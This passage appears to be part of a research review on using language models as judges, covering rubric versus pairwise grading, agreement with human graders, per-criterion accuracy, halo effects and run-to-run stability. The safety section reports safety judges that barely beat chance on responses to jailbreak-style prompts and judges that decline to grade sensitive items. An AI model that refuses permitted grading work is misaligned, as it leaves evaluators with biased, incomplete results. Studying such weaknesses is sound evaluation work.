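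*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) used real student work from final exams in four subjects at leading US law schools. According to *GradeLegal* (2026), a later study of German law exams, the judge was GPT-5 and it graded 205 scripts. Nagl reports that GPT-5's scores correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Pairwise comparison with the same rubric did no better than rubric scoring.

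The two results are compatible because each study's reference suits a different method. Cope and colleagues measured agreement with a professor whose rubric the judge was given. Eric Posner, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that a more structured rubric brings a model closer to one professor's approach. Yang and colleagues instead varied six qualities together, which makes a better answer easy to recognise as a whole. Nagl adds that real answers differ in the issues they address, and rubrics are good at recording those differences.

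The comparisons also differed in what the grader was given. On the law exams, the grader had a rubric when comparing answers, so the only change was from scoring to comparing. That change made no difference, but adding the rubric made a clear one. *GradeLegal* found a similar effect for absolute scoring. On German exams, giving GPT-5 a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, measured by a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. The same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so evaluators have to test its effect on their own judge.

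### The case for comparison

The argument for pairwise comparison goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people are more reliable at telling which of two things is greater than at putting a value on one thing alone. Education researchers built on this to develop comparative judgement, a marking method in which examiners compare pairs of student essays and a statistical model uses their choices to place the essays on a scale.

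Yang and colleagues' summary of this research says that comparative judgement was more reliable than rubric marking for complex work such as essays, and less demanding for examiners. New examiners could be about as reliable as experienced ones. Comparative judgement also picked up qualities that are hard to write into a rubric, such as creativity and persuasiveness. But examiners with rubrics can reach high agreement too, and high agreement under either method may mean only that everyone responds to the same surface features. The lawyers' response to length is an example of how that could happen.

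*Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) gives a further reason to expect model judges to agree with people better when they compare answers, which is that developers use comparisons to align chat models with human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. The researchers found that existing ways of calibrating direct scores were not enough to align them with human judgments, even with human-labelled data. Their method, PAIRS, searches for the most probable ranking given the judge's comparisons and uses the judge's uncertainty to limit the number of comparisons.

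This finding is consistent with the result on conference papers. Moving a threshold helps only if the scores already rank the answers well, and GPT-4o-mini's absolute scores ranked the papers as well as its comparisons did. If a judge's scores put answers in the wrong order, the evaluator needs new information, which comparisons can provide. Other results suggest that comparisons often help. Jeong and colleagues found that comparisons matched human choices more closely than scores did on the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, and Nagl cites a 2025 study in which ranking student essays by comparison worked better than scoring them.

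Human evaluation of machine translation moved in the opposite direction, from comparisons to direct scores. WMT, the field's main annual competition, ranked translation systems from people's comparisons until 2016. From 2017 it had people score each translation separately from 0 to 100, and adjusted for how lenient each person was and how much of the scale they used. This suggests that direct scores can replace comparisons when an evaluator has many graders and corrects for how they use the scale, as recalibration did for the conference papers.

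Nagl considers comparison better suited to leaderboards than to exams, because a bare preference gives a student no feedback on individual criteria and no grade that would stay the same in another year's class. German law also entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which a preference can't supply.

### What agreement with people can establish

Human ratings are noisy, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has

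reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) is 0.96. The ICLR reviewers were much less consistent. One reviewer's reliability was 0.327, which gives 0.663 for the average of about four. Even a perfect judge could not be expected to exceed a correlation of √0.663, or about 0.81, with that average. A single reviewer reached 0.445 against the average of the others, more than twice the 0.204 of GPT-4o-mini's absolute scores.

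Noise in human ratings also makes it easy to overrate a judge. In one legal benchmark that Nagl lists, three judges agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. A majority verdict is less noisy than one attorney's opinion and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the judges are better than the attorneys. With the law professors' reliability of 0.58, two professors' grades would correlate at 0.58, but one professor's grades would correlate at √0.58, or 0.76, with the average of a large panel. A judge that correlated at 0.70 with the panel average would therefore agree with it less than a single professor would, even though 0.70 is higher than the correlation between two professors.

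*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrects for this by evaluating people by the same standard as the judge. The usual method often made judges look as good as people or better. Under the same standard, people did better than the judges overall on all three benchmarks, two of which covered code summaries and descriptions of code changes.

When an evaluator uses human ratings to choose between absolute scoring and comparison, a bias that the raters share with one method is a more serious problem than random noise in the ratings. Noise lowers both methods' correlation with the ratings by about the same proportion, so it makes a real difference between the methods harder to detect but doesn't reverse it. If human raters mistakenly prefer longer answers, and the judge also prefers them when it compares, comparison will agree better with the raters because both favor length.

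A judge's scores can also correlate well with human scores and still be too lenient, as with the Brazilian exam essays, and leniency can decide whether an answer passes. Nagl's survey includes an extreme case from a Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A language-model judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

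Measuring judges by their agreement with a majority can also penalize a defensible judgment. Posner told the University of Chicago Law School that exams probably have "a distribution of reasonable grades" rather than one objective grade. On a Thai bar exam where the grading rules left a question open, 22 of 26 model judges scored in or near the range that most examiners favoured, and none reproduced the minority view, which was also defensible.

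One way to avoid these problems is to test judges against something other than ratings. Huang and Zhou looked up how often other researchers had since cited 126 of the ICLR papers. Citations partly measure popularity, but they don't come from the reviewers. The reviewers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.568 with citations, compared with 0.308 for the judge's Elo ratings and 0.238 for its absolute scores. The judge's best method, with a correlation of 0.380, combined comparison and scoring. It read five papers in one prompt and gave each a mark from 1 to 10. On the full set of 232 papers, that method agreed with the reviewers slightly less than absolute scores or Elo ratings did.

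## Studies of the separate criteria: accuracy, reasoning, helpfulness and safety

Most of the human ratings in the previous section were verdicts on a whole paper or exam script. A rubric splits that verdict into criteria, and a judge can be good at one and poor at another because each needs different knowledge or skills. For factual accuracy, the judge has to know whether the claims are true. For reasoning clarity, it has to follow an argument, and for helpfulness, it has to work out what the user wanted. For safety compliance, it has to know the policy and recognise content that breaks it.

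### Factual accuracy

A judge with no reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned that water always boils at 100 °C, it will pass a confident answer about cooking pasta that makes the same mistake. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the general point that a model's own performance on a task may limit its validity as a judge of that task.

In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, applied human-written criteria to four sets of texts that people had also rated. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for chatbot replies and dialogue, around 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. The paper concludes that judges capture people's preferences for clarity and fluency but struggle with criteria that depend on facts.

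The need to check facts may not explain the whole drop, because the judges also disagreed with people about the coherence of summaries, which can be judged without outside knowledge. The high figures are also uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested newer judges on samples from the same chatbot and dialogue sets, and their average agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for chatbot replies and about 0.5 for dialogue. Unlike a correlation, weighted kappa is lower when a judge is too harsh or too lenient, so the two studies are only roughly comparable.

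A detailed expert rubric can supply some of the missing knowledge, but it doesn't make every judge accurate. Dev and colleagues had five judges grade 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. Three biologists with doctorates had graded the same answers. With the whole rubric in one prompt, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the biologists' average by 12% of the scale. Three research assistants with little biology training were off by 19% using the same rubric, although the gap was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for differences between graders. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 26%.

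A reference answer helps more directly, because the judge can compare two texts instead of recalling facts. A later section covers how much accuracy judges lose without one. However, the reference answer has to be good. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected human verdicts on whether answers were correct. According to *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), that study covered 1,200 answers and showed that the quality of the reference affects the judge's performance. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) adds that judges that have only reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't fix this, because they all make the same mistake.

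The criterion also has to say how specific an answer must be. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Almost all the disagreements went one way: the judge rejected 10.8% of the answers although people accepted them, and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required. The instructions for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) settle such cases in advance. They count an underspecified answer as wrong, and they allow extra detail if it is correct. A criterion for the pasta question could do the same:

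> Pass the answer if it gives the same cause as the official answer. Fail it if it is less specific, for example "water behaves differently up there" instead of "water boils at a lower temperature". Extra detail is fine if it is true. Ignore length.

Such detail can make a judge much stricter without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten judges mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but design choices rarely changed their accuracy. This can happen when a judge wrongly passes fewer answers but wrongly fails more. Suppose one judge wrongly passes 30 of the 600 answers and wrongly fails 10, while another wrongly passes 10 and wrongly fails 30. Both make 40 mistakes, but the second judge's pass rate is almost 7 percentage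 points lower.

### Clear reasoning and valid reasoning

The four-criterion rubric described reasoning clarity as whether each step follows from the last and a reader can follow it. Those are two different qualities. Consider this explanation:

> Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so the pan comes to the boil sooner. That is why pasta takes longer to cook.

The argument is easy to follow, and its first sentence is true. But it is invalid, because water reaching the boil sooner is no reason for pasta to take longer. The judge has to work through the argument to notice this.

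Judges often reward the appearance of good reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model judge consistently overvalued "stylistic conformity and verbosity" in the Polish exam for a procurement appeals board, where it gave high marks to judgments that the examiners failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns against treating fluent medical language as clinical competence. In studies where models assigned diagnosis codes, judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones, which made the models look better than they were.

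Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how well judges notice one common flaw, a conclusion that goes further than its evidence. They made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, and others made the claim overreach, with human annotators deciding which did. For each of seven judges, the researchers calculated two rates:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

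R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A good judge scores high on both stability (S) and sensitivity to meaningful changes (R). A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. When the judges were set to be similarly stable, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so they missed about two-thirds of the meaningful changes.

All seven judges noticed when a claim had been broadened more often than when it had been made more certain, by 12 percentage points on average. For example, if a study finds that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin, changing "one river basin" to "all basins" broadens the claim, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" makes it more certain. A rubric for reasoning could therefore include a separate item on whether the answer's certainty matches its evidence.

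Identifying why an argument fails is harder than noticing that it does. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used a judge to sort the mistakes of twelve models into categories. More than one category applied to 50.1% of the failures, and the procedure kept whichever it tested for first. Changing the order of the tests changed the main category's share by up to fifty percentage points. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each type of mistake avoids this problem because the judge can then record several types for the same answer.

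Judges also disagree with each other more about analysis than about content. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply yes-or-no criteria to research reports written by AI systems. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% for criteria about listing items or covering a topic in depth. For reasoning, two narrower questions are easier to apply than one broad one:

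> Does every step follow from the ones before it? If not, quote the first that doesn't.
>
> Could a reader with no specialist knowledge follow the explanation?

### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the vaguest of the four criteria, because almost any good quality makes an answer more helpful. For comparisons, Wang and colleagues prompted the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Under such a prompt, a judge can justify preferring a longer or more elaborate answer even if the user wanted a short one.

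Judges are also poor at noticing when an answer is too long. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. The model detected 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too wordy. If the helpfulness criterion doesn't cover padding, a judge like this one will rarely penalise it.

Even with separate criteria, LLM judges can match human ratings less often than a fixed guess. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested judges on a sample from HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies that people rated for helpfulness and other qualities. A baseline that gave every reply the same scores matched the human ratings exactly in 60.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 46.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 39.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

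The fixed guess did well because so many of the ratings were the same, but it would be useless for telling a good reply from a bad one. Under exact agreement, a near miss also counts as a complete failure. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, these three judges all gave lower average scores than people did. The researchers suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state, such as reserving low scores for serious failures. Writing such conventions into the rubric might bring a judge's scores closer to people's.

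*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, limits each rubric item to one thing, as Rao and Callison-Burch do, and also requires that its score not depend on the other items. For the pasta question, helpfulness could become two items:

> Does the answer tell the user what to do differently?
>
> Is everything in it relevant to the question?

Scoring the criteria independently helps preserve their intended weights. Suppose accuracy has 40% of the weight and helpfulness 20%. If the judge also lowers the helpfulness score whenever it finds a factual error, one mistake can affect 60% of the total. An evaluator who wants accuracy to count that much can raise its weight directly. Otherwise, the helpfulness criterion should state that factual errors count only under accuracy.

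### Safety compliance

Safety judges usually agree closely with people on the fixed test sets that developers use to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether this agreement holds for other responses. The researchers collected four open-weight models' responses to harmful requests, including adversarial prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards. People labelled 6,642 of these responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful.

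The researchers then tested four specialised safety judges on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. They report that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. These responses differed from the validation sets in who wrote them, what they were about and how far adversarial prompts had distorted their style, and the effects of these differences combined unpredictably.

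People labelled only the 6,642 responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and they rated 5,205 of them as harmless, so that first judge was wrong on 78%. Selecting responses this way removed most of the clear refusals, which are easy to grade, so the safety judges' error rate of about half may not hold for all answers. The four judges are also small or old by current standards.

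Dev and colleagues found that judges did much better on 596 answers from HarmBench, which also supplied the requests for the coin-flip study. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the human harm scores by about 10% of the scale. The answers came with the benchmark and had not been filtered to remove easy cases, and the judges were stronger general-purpose models. A safety judge's published accuracy is therefore of little use to an evaluator unless the test answers resemble the ones the judge will grade.

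What the judge has to assess also matters. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, evaluated twelve commercial models on chemical and biological risks. They scored defence, meaning how well a model kept to its limits under pressure, separately from harm, meaning how usable the content was once it complied. Judges from different model families agreed with each other less on harm than on defence. Three experts checked a sample:

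| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts (ICC) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between judge and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Judge's average score above the experts', out of 100 | 23.8 | 18.4 |

The difference probably arises because a refusal is visible in the text, whereas assessing whether dangerous instructions would work takes expertise. The judge gave higher scores than the experts for both defence, where a high score is good, and harm, where a high score is bad. It therefore made the models look better defended, but more dangerous once they complied. Jin and colleagues use the judge's scores only to rank models.

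Some judges refuse to grade sensitive material. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another declined none with the same prompts. Software that records refusals as formatting errors hides them, and leaving out the refused items biases the results because they are probably the most sensitive. The evaluator should report how many verdicts are missing or send those items to another judge.

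A safety criterion is easier to apply if it lists what the policy forbids and separates compliance from severity. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI that supports caregivers, uses a separate judge prompt for each criterion and specifies the conditions under which an answer fails automatically.

### Criteria that collapse into one impression

A rubric with four criteria provides four kinds of information only if the judge scores each criterion independently. Feuer and colleagues tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared each model's answer with a baseline model's answer and, in a single call, scored it on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They also gave an overall verdict.

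For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93, so an evaluator could predict the correctness scores almost perfectly from the style scores. Conciseness was the main exception, but the judges mostly ignored it in their overall verdicts.

The researchers also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the criteria, using the model

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

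They chose the weights b that fitted each judge's verdicts best, and tried a version with squares and products of the scores as well. The share of the variance that neither version could explain ranged from about a quarter to nine-tenths:

| Judge | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60 to 61% |
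| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87 to 90% |

Neither result is conclusive. Strong systems tend to be better than weak ones at most things, so some correlation between criteria is real. The judges were also prompted to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject. If a judge gave correctness more weight on a mathematics question and style more weight on a writing task, a model with one fixed set of weights could not explain the difference. The judges are also old models, and they always had a rival answer in view, so the figures may not apply to absolute scoring.

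Human graders show the halo effect too. Sunkavalli measured it in language-model judges that scored essays on several criteria at once. The method removes what the essay's overall quality and the judge's leniency explain, then measures how strongly what remains of the scores correlates across criteria. When the judges and trained human raters graded the same essays with the same criteria, there was no credible evidence that the judges showed more halo. In an initial comparison, the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as the humans, but the two groups had graded different essays with different rubrics.

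### One call for all criteria or one for each

In Sunkavalli's test, grading each criterion in its own call halved the halo effect. But separate calls don't reliably make the total score more accurate. Dev and colleagues compared a single rubric prompt with two ways of splitting it. For the two scientific tasks, the judge marked each item as met or unmet in a separate call, and software added the results. For harmful requests, another model first broke the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. The table shows each judge's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

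| Judge | Biology: one prompt | Biology: split | DNA ordering: one prompt | DNA ordering: split | Harmful requests: one prompt | Harmful requests: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
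| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

On the biology questions, splitting the rubric across separate prompts helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but only Haiku's improvement was large compared with the margin of error. Smaller models may struggle to keep track of up to 22 criteria in one prompt. On the DNA-ordering task, where an AI agent had to place an order with a supplier, every judge was more accurate with the whole rubric in one prompt.

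The large losses on harmful requests are weak evidence against separate criteria. A model had written new text for the sub-criteria, and software had tuned their weights on synthetic answers. Either change could have added errors even if scoring the criteria separately did not.

Two other studies held the criteria fixed and compared scoring them together with scoring them separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did this with three judges on nine sets of human-rated texts and reached the same main conclusions either way. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of systems. An evaluator who only needs a ranking or a total can therefore start with one prompt. Separate calls are more useful when the individual scores matter, for example to see whether a system fails on accuracy or on clarity.

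### Yes-or-no items and five-point scales

Yes-or-no items at first appear more reliable than graded ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of 100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on 87% of verdicts for factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. Its match rate was 38 to 58% on four criteria with graded scales, including helpfulness.

But a guess between two options is right more often than a guess among five. The judge was also within one step of the reference on 85 to 93% of the graded scores. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for naturalness, one of the graded criteria, although the naturalness figure includes partial credit for near misses. Because factual accuracy was the only yes-or-no criterion, the effect of the format can't be separated from that of the subject.

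Some other evidence supports yes-or-no items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a 2025 study, CheckEval, in which checklists of such items raised agreement. With graded scales, the choice of scale also affects the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that when a judge rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the scale alone could shift its measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

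A yes-or-no item loses information when quality comes in degrees. On the four-criterion rubric's accuracy scale, an answer that gives the right cause but makes one wrong supporting claim gets a 3. If the only item is "Is every claim correct?", that answer fails, and so does one that gives the wrong cause. Using two items, one for the main claim and one for the supporting claims, distinguishes these answers. Clarity is harder to split this way, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend graded levels when the differences between levels are meaningful.

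## Studies that give the same judge the same answer again

Part of the disagreement between judges and people comes from run-to-run variation in the judge. To measure this variation, researchers have to ask for the verdict again with the same answer, rubric, prompt and settings. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), a study of judges that rate peer reviews, first found almost no agreement between a judge's repeated ratings (a kappa of 0.09) because the prompt had changed between runs.

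### Repeated comparisons of close answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. They also scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. For the comparisons, the study calculates a flip rate for each question:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

If a judge picks the same answer in 40 of 50 runs of a question, its flip rate for that question is 20%. The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini (13.6% overall), but the medians were only 4% and 6%. For each judge, eight of the 29 questions produced about three-quarters of the flips, and at least eight others produced none in 50 runs.

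The two judges were often unstable on different questions. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% and GPT-4.1-mini had 0%. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie. Guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would give a flip rate of about 67%, although the paper calls 56% worse than a coin flip.

These rates are high partly because the researcher deliberately chose pairs of good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Verdicts would flip less often on pairs with an obvious winner. The narrow range of quality also lowers the ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77 given earlier for the two judges' separate scores.

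Scoring each answer separately would not have picked winners more consistently on these pairs. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. With gaps that small, scoring each answer once would put the wrong answer ahead at least a third of the time, ignoring ties.

### How position bias enters the flip rate

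The researcher shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some flips could come from position bias. Shuffling raises the flip rate only if the order changes which answer the judge usually prefers, as in the second row of this invented example:

| | Answer wins when shown first | Answer wins when shown second | Average flip rate with the order fixed | Flip rate with the order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
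| Same favourite in both orders | 90% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Favourite depends on the order | 90% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The paper doesn't report flips separately for each order of the answers. It also uses the label A both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, so readers can't tell from its results how many flips come from position bias.

A second test at temperature 0 gives a rough idea of how many flips come from answer order. The judges had to return only a label, so at temperature 0 they should nearly always return the most probable one, and most remaining flips would come from changes in the order. The average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose flip rate on one question was 50%. If the researcher shuffled the order in this test too and recorded verdicts by answer rather than by position, position bias explains little of GPT-4o-mini's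 flip rate but could explain more of GPT-4.1-mini's.

Verdicts also change when the order stays fixed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, four judges graded answers from ten systems ten times at temperature 0. In the comparisons, a baseline answer always came first. The table shows how often two runs disagreed. This measure gives higher figures than the flip rate above, so GPT-4o-mini's flip rate of 13.3% would be about 18% on this measure.

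| Judge | Arena-Hard comparisons | AlpacaEval comparisons | Which of two answers scores higher on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

The higher figures for MT-Bench don't prove that separate scoring is less stable. They come from comparing ten fairly recent systems with each other. Close calls should be less common in the other two columns, which compare each system with an old GPT-4 model.

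As with the two OpenAI judges, Gemini's verdicts changed on only a minority of items. At least one change occurred on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those comparisons two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

### How many repeats a stable majority takes

An evaluator can run a comparison several times and take the majority verdict. To find out how many runs this takes, *The Coin Flip Judge?* drew smaller samples from each question's 50 verdicts and checked how often a sample's majority verdict matched the majority of all 50.

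| Questions | Runs needed for a 90% match | Runs needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

The average of eleven runs is therefore too many for most clear cases and too few for close ones. If each run independently picks the judge's usual winner with probability p, a majority of three picks it with probability

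p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge gives its more common verdict with probability p on each independent run, the majority of three runs matches that verdict 97% of the time when p is 0.9 but only 65% of the time when p is 0.6. With p at 0.6, eleven runs raise this to 75%, and reaching 95% takes about 65 runs. It makes more sense to run every comparison a few times, repeat only those with split verdicts, and record a tie if the verdicts stay split than to run every comparison many times.

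The paper counts a single-run comparison as incorrect whenever it differs from the majority verdict, which happens in about 14 of every 100 comparisons. But the majority can also be wrong, because more repeats show only which answer the judge usually prefers.

Repeating the judgment also helps when answers are scored separately. Averaging three GPT-4o-mini scores for the same answer would raise reliability from 0.58 to 0.81, according to the Spearman–Brown formula in the section on human ratings.

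### Differences between benchmarks and criteria

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times on three benchmarks. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with itself. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good.

| Judge | SummaC: is the summary consistent with its source? | MT-Bench: which conversation is better? |
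|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The judges were less consistent on comparisons than on the yes-or-no question, but the two benchmarks also differ in material and difficulty, so the method may not be the cause.

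On SummEval, the judges scored four criteria separately from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen3 agreed well with themselves on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had poor self-agreement on fluency. The measure could explain part of the poor result. Like the ICC, alpha falls when nearly all answers get the same score. If a judge gives one of two labels 95% of the time, two unrelated runs will match on 90.5% of answers by chance, so 90% agreement would be no better than chance. If most of the summaries are fluent, a few changed scores are enough to produce a low alpha.

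Newer judges can be very consistent on narrow criteria. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 applied pass-or-fail criteria to 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that GPT-5.6 Luna, scoring on graded scales, repeated its score on 71 of 82 items (87%). The judges and tasks also differed, so the format of the criteria may explain only part of the gap.

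The same study ran Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion, five times on a set of chemistry answers. Across the runs, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 40% and 60%. An evaluator who can see a judge's probabilities could therefore use them to decide which items to repeat.

### Why averages are steadier than single scores

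*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times on scales from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of a single item's score between runs was typically 0.043 to 0.054. The average over all the items was much steadier, with 95% confidence intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

Averages are steadier than single scores because a rerun raises some scores and lowers others, and these changes mostly cancel. If the changes are independent across items, the standard deviation of an average over n items is the single-item standard deviation divided by √n. For 200 items and a single-item standard deviation of 0.05, the result is 0.05 / √200, or about 0.0035.

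Even these narrow intervals are too wide to separate adjacent systems in a crowded ranking. The benchmark's summarization scores for 39 systems run from 0.46 to 0.78, so adjacent systems differ by about 0.008 on average. The comparison is rough because the summarization scores also include measures that don't use a judge.

Rankings in *Pinned and Still Unstable* followed the same pattern. Gemini's reruns changed thousands of individual verdicts but never changed which systems were in the top five, although the order of two nearly equal Llama models changed in 4 of 10 runs. Claude Haiku changed far fewer verdicts, yet its top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two systems were almost tied for fifth place. How stable a ranking is therefore depends on the gaps between systems as well as on the judge.

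### New answers and new verdicts

All these studies keep the answers fixed. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* also measured how much a system's result changes when it answers the questions again. Three systems each answered 120 expert questions about office documents three times. A panel of three judges then graded each set of answers three times, checking it against a list of short statements that good answers should make, 5,414 in total. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points of accuracy.

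| System | Between sets of answers | Between gradings of the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The ratios of 1.6 to 3.1 given earlier compare these standard deviations, which the paper labels as variances. The ratios of the actual variances are about 2.6 to 9.6.

This affects how an evaluator should spend a limited number of gradings. Suppose there is money to grade GPT-5.5 three times. Grading one set of answers three times leaves a standard deviation of

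√(0.45² + 0.15² / 3) = 0.46

Grading three new sets once each gives

√((0.45² + 0.15²) / 3) = 0.27

The second option is much more precise, although the system has to answer the questions three times.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each system produced only three sets of answers. The researchers collected the answers through public chat websites between early April and mid-May 2026, so product updates may have added to the variation among answers. The judges' variation was small partly because a majority of three judges decided each verdict and the benchmark averaged thousands of narrow verdicts. With one judge and a broad score from 1 to 10, grading the same answer repeatedly could matter more.

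### What temperature 0 fixes

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the deliberate randomness in a judge's output. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested this by having a judge score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. At all three temperatures, the average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the answers' intended levels of sycophancy. Ranking these answers was easy, however, because the researchers had chosen them from three widely separated levels.

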